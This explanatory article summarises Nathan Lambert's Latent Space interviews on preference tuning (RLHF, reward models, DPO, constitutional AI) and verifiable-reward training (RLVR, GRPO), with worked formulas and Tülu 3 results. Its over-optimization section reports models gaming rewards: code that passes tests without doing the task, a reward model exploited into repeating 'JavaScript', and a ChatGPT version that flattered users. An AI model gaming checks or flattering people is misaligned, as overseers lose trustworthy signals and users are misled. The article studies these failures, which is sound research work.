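# Nathan Lambert on the Latent Space podcast: preference tuning, verifiable rewards and open models

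## The two interviews, and how training on human preferences works

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who works on post-training, which makes a language model useful and well behaved after it has learned to predict text. The leading AI companies publish only part of how they do this, and much of Lambert's work is reproducing their methods in the open. In two long interviews on the podcast Latent Space, in January 2024 and July 2025, he explained two of those methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model so that its answers score higher on a measure learned from people's judgements. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the subject of the later interview, takes the reward from a program that checks whether an answer is right.

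Lambert came to language models from robotics. He started a doctorate in electrical engineering at Berkeley in 2017, planning to study microscopic machines. In *Farewell Ai2*, on his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that he realized on arrival that he should be doing AI instead. He finished in 2022 and joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he wrote a blog post on RLHF that spread widely, and Hugging Face had him form a team to work on it. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where he worked until 2026.

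Latent Space is a podcast and newsletter for engineers who build with AI. Its hosts are swyx, founder of Smol AI, and Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the venture firm Decibel. By its own count, it had more than 10 million readers and listeners in 2025.

### The record of appearances

The first interview, Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, runs for 85 minutes and is more like a lecture with questions. Lambert had recently given the talk at Stanford and had said he wanted to record it again, so swyx invited him to present it on the show with slides.

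He next appeared at a one-day conference that Latent Space held in Vancouver in December 2024, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning meeting. The programme (Latent Space, 2024) listed him for a morning talk on open models with his Ai2 colleague Luca Soldaini and an afternoon talk on reasoning by himself. In the recording of the morning session, *2024 in Open Models* (2024), Soldaini gives the Ai2 talk, and swyx later recalled that Soldaini did it and Lambert "supported". Lambert gave the afternoon talk and published it on Interconnects as *the state of reasoning* (2025). In June 2025 he gave a 19-minute talk, *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models* (2025), at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco.

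The second full interview, Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), came out on 31 July 2025 and lasts almost 80 minutes. *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat* (2026), a February 2026 episode that also carries Lambert's name, is a recording of a live discussion rather than a third interview. Lambert hosted the discussion with the writer Sebastian Raschka, and swyx joined as the newcomer. They talked about companies training models on a rival's outputs and about a coding benchmark.

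### Three stages

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Its first and longest training, on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, teaches it to continue a text, but the resulting model tends not to answer the user. In *Lecture 1* of a later course on the subject, Lambert shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida in 2006 and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, the same model after Ai2's post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

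In the 2024 interview, Lambert divided the process of getting from one to the other into three stages: instruction tuning, collecting preference data, and optimizing against those preferences. Each stage needs what the previous one produces. For example, people can only compare answers usefully once the model gives reasonably good ones.

Instruction tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good replies. Lambert's example of a source was Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The training is the same next-token prediction as before, applied to the replies. This stage also introduces the chat template, the fixed format that separates a user's words from the model's and from standing instructions such as "act like a pirate". Lambert gave this stage the fewest slides and called it the most practical one for most people. It takes little computing power, and a small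 team can write the examples by hand.

The first stage is limited because somebody has to supply the good reply. The second stage avoids this because, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Lambert took this observation from a 2018 position paper by several of the researchers who had developed the method. A reader who could not write a good poem, for example, can still say which of two poems is better. The paper also assumed that a system can learn what users intend accurately enough. Lambert was less keen on that idea and said that he did not know what it meant.

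The idea is older than chatbots. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built a system called TAMER, in which a person scored an agent's actions and the agent learned to earn higher scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between two attempts by a simulated agent, then trained the agent on those choices. In some environments the agent learned faster this way than from the environment's built-in reward, which still surprised Lambert. He thought this was probably because a person watching a whole attempt takes in more than the algorithm gets from one moment of it. Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarizing Reddit posts in 2020. In 2022 InstructGPT established the three-stage recipe that others then copied. By Lambert's figures, it used about 10,000 instruction examples, 100,000 comparisons and 100,000 prompts in the final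 stage.

Collecting comparisons is slow. An annotator sees two replies to the same conversation and marks a preference, often on a scale from 1 to 8, where 1 means the first reply is much better, 8 means the second is much better, and 4 or 5 means they are close. Annotators follow long written instructions that set priorities, such as how to weigh factual accuracy against harmlessness. Lambert tried the task at Hugging Face and disliked it because each judgement meant reading several paragraphs of machine-written text.

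He also thought the quality of the answers in a pair mattered a lot. Two good answers give an interesting signal, and a good answer with a bad one is reasonable to include, but two bad answers teach the model to prefer one failure to another. Much of the data his team gathered at Hugging Face was pairs of bad answers, and they did not know whether they could use it.

### From comparisons to a score

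The final stage needs a numerical score for how good any answer is, and comparisons do not directly give one. Lambert told Latent Space that many groups had asked people to rate single answers from 0 to 10 and trained a model on the ratings, and that "it didn't really work". He cited no experiment and gave no reason. A plausible reason is that one annotator may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5, whereas people can pick the better of two answers without sharing a scale.

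What did work was a statistical model from the 1950s, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

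The reward model is the network that estimates these scores. To build one, engineers take a language model and replace its last layer, so that it puts out a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. They then run both answers of a pair through it, the chosen and the rejected, and adjust its parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

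| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

An untrained reward model cannot distinguish the winning answer from the losing one, so it starts near the second row. Training pushes the two scores apart, and it pushes hardest where the model is most wrong. The strength of the push equals one minus the probability in the middle column, so it is 0.88 for a pair with a gap of −2 and only 0.12 for a pair with a gap of 2. The same loss can also be written as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). Lambert mentioned this kind of rewriting because the formulas in OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers look different, and a reader could easily mistake them for two methods.

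Researchers test a reward model on pairs of answers it has not seen, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose. Lambert put the usual figure at 65 to 75 percent, compared with 50 for random guessing. The score that drives the next stage of training therefore ranks the two answers differently from the person about a quarter to a third of the time. Some of that is because people disagree with each other, and Lambert did not expect anyone to reach 100 percent. One of his larger doubts about the method was what such a score represents.

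### The objective, and the penalty for drifting

In the third stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert writes the quantity to be maximized as

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, x is a prompt and y is π's answer. E is the average over many prompts and answers. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the end of instruction tuning.

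KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. One can estimate it by taking many answers written by the new model, subtracting the logarithm of each answer's probability under the old model from the logarithm of its probability under the new one, and averaging the differences. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model produces more text that the old one would rarely have written. People often call it a distance, but it is not a true one, because measuring from the old model to the new gives a different result.

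The constant β controls how heavily the new model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the new model is about three million times as likely as the reference model to write an odd answer that scores 3. The logarithm of three million is about 15, so the penalty is 1.5, leaving a total of 1.5. A plainer answer scores 2 and has become about seven times as likely, so its penalty is 0.2 and its total is 1.8. The plainer answer therefore comes out ahead, whereas the odd one would have won without the penalty.

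Lambert said that without the penalty, training "just doesn't work at all". He attributed this to overfitting. Preference data is scarce, and the model can overfit to frequent patterns in it, such as a punctuation habit or a stray token left over from a calculator tool. The reward model is also imprecise, and it was trained on ordinary answers. Without a constraint, the model being trained will eventually produce strange text that scores well for no good reason. The penalty keeps its output close to the kind of text for which the scores are meaningful. Lambert added that little had been published on this point and that he was passing on practitioners' shared experience. His claim leaves open how large β has to be.

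The algorithm that did the updating in the early systems was proximal policy optimization (PPO). A round of it goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the model answer them.
2. Score each answer with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty.
3. Compare the result with what a further component, the value function, had predicted for that prompt.
4. Make answers that beat the prediction more likely, and the others less.

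This set-up requires running two copies of the language model, plus the reward model and the value function, and Lambert called it messy. PPO also has its own KL limit, which confuses newcomers. It restricts how far a single update can move the model from its state just before that update, whereas the penalty in the objective keeps the model close to the reference model throughout training. Lambert thought such details mattered little compared with good data and sound infrastructure, and said he did not regularly think about the equations. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), already worked without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop.

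### Why it is barely reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning normally means trial and error in an environment that responds to each action. A standard exercise in Lambert's course is a cart with a pole balanced on it. At each step the program receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle, pushes left or right, and earns one point if the pole is still up. Each push affects where the cart and pole will be at the next step, so the program must learn to consider later points when choosing a push.

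RLHF has almost none of this. "It's not like we're doing real RL," Lambert told Latent Space. The prompt comes from a fixed list, and the model writes one answer, gets one score for the whole answer, and moves on to an unrelated prompt. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, which pays out once per pull and is unchanged afterwards. A chatbot's real environment would be a person who reads the reply and responds, but Lambert said that putting tens of thousands of live human responses into a training run was "very far away from working". The reward model takes that person's place and returns only a number.

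Each of the hundreds of tokens in an answer can be seen as an action that changes what comes next, but it changes only the model's own text, and nothing from outside enters until the score arrives at the end. Fanelli asked whether step-by-step reasoning made a difference, since each step could count as a new state. Lambert replied that rewarding each step makes the signal finer without adding any interaction, and that the field had not settled how to describe it.

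Lambert thought that what OpenAI did between versions of ChatGPT was closer to real reinforcement learning. The company watched how people used the model, noticed faults such as long-windedness or needless refusals, trained a new reward model on a mixture of its own data and users' prompts, and ran RLHF again. In this process, the world responds to what the model does, but over months instead of seconds. Lambert guessed that the work mostly consisted of fixing one problem only to have another appear, and said he felt years away from working on it.

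## January 2024: what preference tuning does, and what was not known

Lambert's main doubt in the first interview was about the reward model, which practitioners also call a preference model. He found the second name a little annoying because "there's no inductive bias of what a preference is". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model before it sees any data. In robotics, Lambert's old field, engineers can hope that a dynamics model, which predicts how a machine will move, mirrors the physical world. But a preference model is just a language model with a different last layer. It can use any pattern that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, so if annotators tend to pick the longer answer, it may reward length.

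He had the same reservation about written principles. Anthropic had published a constitution, a list of principles for its model Claude, but Lambert said this did not mean the model believed them: "It's just trained to prioritize these things." He thought nobody knew how preference data related to any specific value a company might write down.

### Whether preferences fit on one scale

RLHF assumes that people have preferences and that a single number can represent them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this assumption through the fields RLHF borrows from. In control engineering, a cost is a physical quantity, such as the energy a machine uses. In research on animal learning, a reward is a measure of how good an action is. Reinforcement learning borrowed both ideas and assumes that the same action in the same situation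 always earns the same score. People's preferences change with time and context, so the mathematical guarantees for fixed rewards do not apply to them.

The usual justification for using one number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It concerns one person choosing between gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

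- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

If a person's preferences meet all four, there is a function u that gives every outcome a number, and the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its average u is higher.

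The episode treated the theorem loosely. Its notes describe such a function as something people usually have, but the theorem does not establish that anyone meets the conditions. Lambert also spoke of weighting the probabilities of different people, although the theorem is not about combining people's preferences. In *Lecture 8* of his later course, he wrote that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Annotators' preferences drift while they work and depend on how the interface presents the choice. When the options are complex, the preferences can also be circular.

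The theorem also fits the data badly because annotators compare two finished texts, not gambles. A ranking of finished texts gives their order but not how strongly people prefer one to another. The Bradley–Terry model infers that strength from how often people choose one answer over the other, which requires a separate assumption.

### Whose preferences

Swyx raised Arrow's impossibility theorem as a further problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules for combining several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that no rule can always produce a consistent ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options without regard to the others, and letting no single person dictate the result.

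The combined preferences of just three annotators can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best a Bradley–Terry reward model can do is give all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one.

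Lambert replied that the labs "just aggregate". He thought they could do so because the data mostly concerns correctness and style, and companies do not want to model anything contestable. Aggregating works for correctness because, when a question has a right answer, annotators disagree only if someone made a mistake, and pooling many labels reduces the effect of mistakes. It works less well for style, where two people can disagree without either being wrong.

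The data also covered more than correctness and style. According to Lambert, OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT flagged answers that expressed opinions or moral judgements, and labs trained models to avoid harmful answers, as each company defined harm. In their 2023 paper, Lambert and colleagues warned that averaging could erase the views of under-represented groups. In 2024 Lambert co-wrote a position paper arguing that social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's work, should guide how developers combine feedback from people who disagree. His course still lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question. Lambert's reply to swyx described what labs did but did not answer the objection.

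The rate at which reward models agree with people cannot settle the matter either. Lambert and colleagues cite studies that found 60 to 75 percent agreement, a slightly wider range than he gave in the interview. Such an average could result from near-ties spread evenly over the data, or from a model that predicts most annotators' preferences well and a minority's badly. Lambert and colleagues proposed reporting agreement separately for different kinds of task.

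Lambert also wondered why nobody tested whether the finished models reflected the priorities set in the annotators' instructions. He supposed that it was hard to trace a behaviour back to the data and to test for something like honesty. He suggested removing every example that annotators had flagged for hallucination and retraining, or collecting two batches of data under different priorities and comparing the resulting models. In *Lecture 8*, he still describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited, and outsiders cannot audit it because the companies keep the data private.

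### Direct preference optimization

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023. It trains on the same pairs of answers as RLHF, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives it from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any given reward r, the model that maximizes this objective is

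π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer to prompt x, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* maximizes the objective because the objective for each prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the model in training. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

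The formula also shows how aggregation can turn a modest majority preference into a near-uniform style. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer an answer with bullet points and 40 percent prefer the same answer in prose. The Bradley–Terry gap between the scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model is equally likely to write either one and β is 0.1, the best model favours bullet points by a factor of exp(4.1), or about 60 to 1, which means it chooses them over prose roughly 98 percent of the time.

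Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to write the answer. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on probabilities the two models can supply:

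loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)])

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The trained model is then about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a gap of 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62. The model therefore assigns a 62 percent probability to the annotator's preference, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69.

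Because the loss depends only on the gap, log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same 62 percent as +2 and −3. But with −1 and −6, the model has become less likely to write the chosen answer as well as the rejected one, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Lambert shows this in a training run of a small Olmo model, where the gap widened while the probability of the chosen answers drifted down.

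### The case for DPO and the case against

DPO's great advantage was its simplicity. The core of the loss takes four lines of code, the model does not have to generate text during training, and developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance. Someone who had worked on OpenAI's early RLHF papers told Lambert they wished they had thought of DPO.

Lambert's main reservation about DPO was that it gives developers less control. Developers who use a separate reward model can train it on one set of prompts, test it, and then train the language model on another set. DPO merges the two steps, and Lambert did not know how much that would matter at the largest scale. Some rewards also suit reinforcement learning better. If the reward is whether a piece of code runs, PPO can use the result directly, whereas someone must first turn the results into pairs for DPO. He had heard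 rumours that PPO and similar methods could produce a better model at the top end, and he believed that Google and OpenAI were not using DPO.

Much of the early evidence for DPO came from one recipe. Lambert considered Hugging Face's Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the first public success with RLHF, a term he stretched to include DPO. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons labelled by an AI model. At Ai2, Lambert and the graduate student Hamish Ivison applied the same recipe to a 70-billion-parameter model, copying every setting, and released their first run as Tülu 2. They did no ablations, which test the effect of each ingredient by changing one at a time. The run showed that DPO worked at that size, but not how much of the gain came from DPO and how much from the data. Lambert said that UltraFeedback improved scores on several tests and that "we don't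 really know why".

He told Latent Space to expect more DPO models than any other kind for the next six months. He added that this would make the debate look settled when it was not, because almost everything published would use DPO. He made the same forecast that spring in a Stanford lecture, *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024), and gave the same reason, that the method was easy to implement and worked with existing training software. Looking back in his course, he describes 2024 as a year of excitement over DPO and its variants, much as 2025 was for reinforcement learning.

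Later work mostly supported his guess about peak performance. Lambert co-wrote one of the 2024 comparisons of DPO and PPO, and in *Lecture 6* he says DPO has a slightly lower ceiling than PPO. DPO is limited by what its fixed set of answers covers, while PPO keeps generating new answers as the model changes. He also writes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

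Open developers still use DPO, usually as one stage among several. Hugging Face and Ai2 applied it to reasoning traces after instruction tuning for their 2025 models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3. Liquid AI used a version of it on LFM2 before a final round of RLVR, and Nvidia combined it with another loss for Nemotron 3. Lambert now says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and he still recommends it to students as the easiest place to start.

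In 2024 Lambert thought leading labs such as OpenAI trained only on pairs in which both answers were good. Olmo 3's developers instead paired answers from a strong model with answers from a very weak one. They were following a 2025 study that found the gap in quality between the paired answers mattered more than which models wrote them.

### Human or AI labels

UltraFeedback was popular partly because human labels cost so much. In the 2024 interview, swyx put a human label at about $10 and one from an OpenAI model at a tenth of a cent. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives $1 to $10 or more for a human label and less than a cent for an AI one. Lambert estimated that Meta had spent at least $6 million to $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, correcting his earlier figure, which was several times higher. Labels can also go out of date. Many practitioners believed PPO needed comparisons of the current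 model's own answers, so the first batch of labels would be of little use by the time the fifth arrived.

He also thought that AI labels might be more accurate. He put human agreement at 60 to 70 percent and GPT-4's at about 80 percent, without specifying what GPT-4 was agreeing with. GPT-4 could score higher by being more consistent than people, even if its judgement were no better. If each annotator independently gives the majority's answer 82 percent of the time, two annotators will agree on about 70 percent of pairs (0.82² + 0.18²), but a model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with any one annotator 82 percent of the time.

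The earliest large-scale use of AI labels was constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022. Lambert thought that most people misunderstood it. It has two parts:

1. The model answers a prompt, critiques its answer against a principle from the constitution, and revises it. After several rounds with different principles, the final answer becomes an example for instruction tuning.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the system draws a principle from the constitution and asks a model which answer fits it better. The choice becomes preference data, and RLHF continues as usual.

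Lambert had expected some check that the answers satisfied the principles, but there was none. The principle influences the choice between two answers, but the stored comparison contains only the answers and a record of which one was chosen. The constitution therefore affects the final model only through an average over many choices, which is why he called its values "not explicit". He guessed that Anthropic had since moved on from the published method.

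It is still unclear how much human labels add. In July 2025 Lambert told Latent Space that whenever he asked people at the leading labs, they said they still used human preference data. He had no access to that data and could not measure how much it helped them. He suspected that it might make people like a model more and keep using it, effects that academic tests barely measured.

In 2024 Lambert called human-written instructions by far the best, but in the later *Lecture 7* he says AI models now write most instruction data better than people can. The evidence on preference data is more mixed. Early studies found that AI feedback could replace human feedback, especially for chat. Two studies from 2025 got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels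 have little noise but more bias, such as a tendency for models to prefer their own writing. More data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, so a large, cheap set of AI labels can still be wrong in a consistent direction.

Swyx connected constitutional AI with OpenAI's new paper on weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI's researchers used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Lambert, who said he was not a safety researcher, had only glanced at the paper. He had seen critics call it safety-washing because it relied on such an old model, and he suspected that OpenAI knew more than it was sharing. He agreed that the two projects shared an intellectual origin, but he wanted a more specific account of how AI-generated data would help.

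### How anyone could tell whether it worked

Lambert advised talking to models instead of trusting their scores. The two standard tests for open chat models, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both used GPT-4 as the judge. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored a reply and a follow-up, and in AlpacaEval it compared each reply with one from an older OpenAI model. Lambert thought a good score on these tests showed only that a model was in the right range. He regretted looking at the graphs in OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper without reading what the model wrote, because the improvement in the writing was an early sign of what became ChatGPT.

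A later failure supports the advice. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. It had done well on the company's benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Lambert notes that only expert testers had objected, saying it "felt off".

The public test Lambert valued most in 2024 was Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. At the time, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 40 points above the June version, so it would win about 56 percent of their direct contests. GPT-4 Turbo was well ahead of both. Lambert guessed that its benchmark scores were about the same as before and that OpenAI had made a model people liked more. He cautioned that outsiders did not know who was voting or what they were asking.

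By July 2025 many people at the leading labs had become cynical about Arena. Meta had promoted its Llama 4 models with an Arena result from a version it did not release, which Lambert called bad execution. He still found the site useful, particularly for choosing the cheapest model that was good enough, and he liked that nobody could ever reach a perfect score on it. According to Lambert, Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling evaluations to companies.

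In January 2024 Lambert said that RLHF had not been shown to improve a model's capabilities. He cited a table in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that listed results on exams such as the LSAT, school mathematics competitions and a sommelier test. As he read it, RLHF had not improved the results, though he noted that outsiders did not know whether OpenAI had other tests internally. Swyx replied that most of the exams were multiple-choice, which RLHF was never meant to help with, and Lambert agreed.

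He thought preference training could conceivably raise such scores if each pair matched a correct answer with a wrong one, but he doubted that the existing data did this. Developers have since built such pairs automatically. In mathematics, they pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", they generate one answer with the instruction and one without it, then use a short program to confirm which answer follows the instruction. Lambert reports that in narrow domains like these, such pairs can work better than pairs ranked by a judge of general quality.

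## July 2025: Tülu 3, verifiable rewards and reasoning models

In November 2024, Lambert's team at Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of models, along with the data, code and recipe. The last stage of training was a method the team named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). By the time Lambert returned to Latent Space eight months later, the method and its name had spread through the field.

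### The Tülu 3 recipe

The team started from the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8, 70 and later 405 billion parameters. Meta built its own assistant models, Llama 3.1 Instruct, from the same base versions, so differences between the two sets of models come from post-training. Lambert said on Latent Space that the team wanted to simplify industry's complicated recipes into something outsiders could modify. His team tracked perhaps 10 to 15 tasks, and he guessed that OpenAI tracked hundreds.

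As Lambert, Morrison and colleagues describe in *Tülu 3* (2024), training had three stages:

1. Instruction tuning on about 940,000 prompts.
2. DPO on comparisons labelled by an AI model, about 271,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one. More prompts raised the scores, but more pairs of answers to the same prompts did not.
3. RLVR on about 30,000 prompts. Half were school and competition mathematics problems, from the datasets GSM8K and MATH. The other half were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

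| Average score | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

Training with verifiable rewards, the stage that became famous, added the least to these averages but did more for the skills it rewarded. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and the 405-billion model's MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3. The 70-billion model's GSM8K score was already 93.5 and did not change.

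At 70 billion parameters, the lead over Meta's model comes entirely from the chat test AlpacaEval and a set of safety tests. Meta's model was slightly ahead on average on the other ten tests. Lambert said in the interview that Meta had different priorities.

### Where the idea and the name came from

Lambert traced RLVR to a conversation with John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Schulman confirmed much of what Lambert had written about post-training and, as Lambert remembered it, added that "everyone just does RL on outputs".

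Costa Huang and Hamish Ivison led most of the technical work. The team first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning from ground truths", but chose "verifiable rewards" because it covered more tasks. Only tasks like mathematics problems have a ground truth. A request for code or a three-paragraph reply has many acceptable answers, but a program can still check whether the code runs or count the paragraphs. The team also wanted a four-letter abbreviation to match RLHF.

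The method's central idea was not new, although Lambert and colleagues call the method novel. Lambert named two similar projects from the same period, VinePPO and Quiet-STaR. VinePPO had already used answer checking to improve models' mathematics. By his account, Tülu 3's contribution was to make rewards based on such checks part of a general recipe covering several kinds of task.

### How RLVR works

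RLVR keeps the RLHF objective and replaces the reward model's score r with the output of a checking function v:

J(π) = E[v(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In Tülu 3, v is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model answers a prompt, for example "What is the sum of all primes below 20?"
2. A program extracts the final number and compares it with the stored answer, 77.
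3. The answer earns 10 or 0, minus the KL penalty. An answer that hits the length limit before finishing gets −10.
4. PPO updates the model, as in RLHF.

The program checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that arrives at 77 still earns the full reward. The team tried adding a reward model's score to the program's reward, but this made the results noisier. They also tried skipping DPO. The model eventually earned as much reward in training, but models that were stronger at the start of this training usually did better on new problems.

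### GRPO

PPO's value function, which predicts the reward, is a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and their scores provide the baseline. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for an answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it:

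A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens in mistaken steps.

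If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the rewards, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term still has an effect. Developers therefore choose problems of medium difficulty. In *Lecture 5* of his course, Lambert describes a common practice of keeping prompts that the model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. During training, some developers also discard any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draw another prompt.

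Lambert had dismissed GRPO when it came out, because DeepSeek presented it as a way to save memory and he thought of efficiency as "just a matter of resources". By July 2025 he thought its way of estimating advantages suited verifiable rewards very well. He still did not think the algorithm usually mattered most. His half-joking recipe for a reasoning model was to keep improving the dataset until time ran out or the scores rose, and only then try the changes proposed in papers.

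Some later work supports him. The OpenThoughts 3 project ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on data and reached strong reasoning in a small model with instruction tuning alone. But Lambert also lists algorithmic changes that lasted, such as the company MiniMax's alternative way of limiting large updates, which ranked best among the methods tested in a later scaling study. MiniMax also found a source of training instability that better data would not have fixed. Running the model's last layer at low precision made the training software and the text-generating software compute different token probabilities.

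### Three kinds of over-optimization

Over-optimization is when a model raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. Lambert told Latent Space that reinforcement learning will change whatever most easily raises the reward. The easiest way to raise the reward depends on where it comes from.

In robotics and control, the simulator can be exploited. Lambert had worked on a project in which a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah cartwheeled into the distance instead of running, with absurdly high scores, in what looked like a glitch. In RLHF, the weak point is the reward model. An early model at Hugging Face ended up printing "JavaScript" over and over. In RLVR, his main example was code that passes its tests without doing the task. He thought mathematics was harder to cheat at, unless the model had a search tool and could look up the solutions. He did not have a real example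 of this but expected that somebody could find one.

Developers' use of the KL penalty fits Lambert's view of mathematics. He reports that many set the penalty's weight, β, to zero when training on single-answer mathematics problems, but that the penalty is returning for long tasks with tools, where training is less stable. Even with a correct checker, training can still worsen skills that the checker doesn't test. Some 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, above the released model, but got worse on other tests.

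Lambert explained sycophancy in the same way. When OpenAI added a reward based on users' feedback, the easiest way to raise it was probably to produce more of what gets a thumbs-up, such as agreeable answers full of bullet points. The model changed a lot because these features were so easy to find.

For code, his remedy was to design rewards that give partial credit for partly correct work and a slight penalty for cheating that a program can detect. He warned that this gets complicated, particularly with several kinds of task in one run, and that partial credit behaves oddly under GRPO. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. If seven of eight programs score zero and one passes half its tests, for a reward of 0.5, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a perfect program would have received. A small penalty fails for the same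 reason, since a cheating program marked down from 1 to 0.9 still gets +2.65 if the seven honest attempts score zero.

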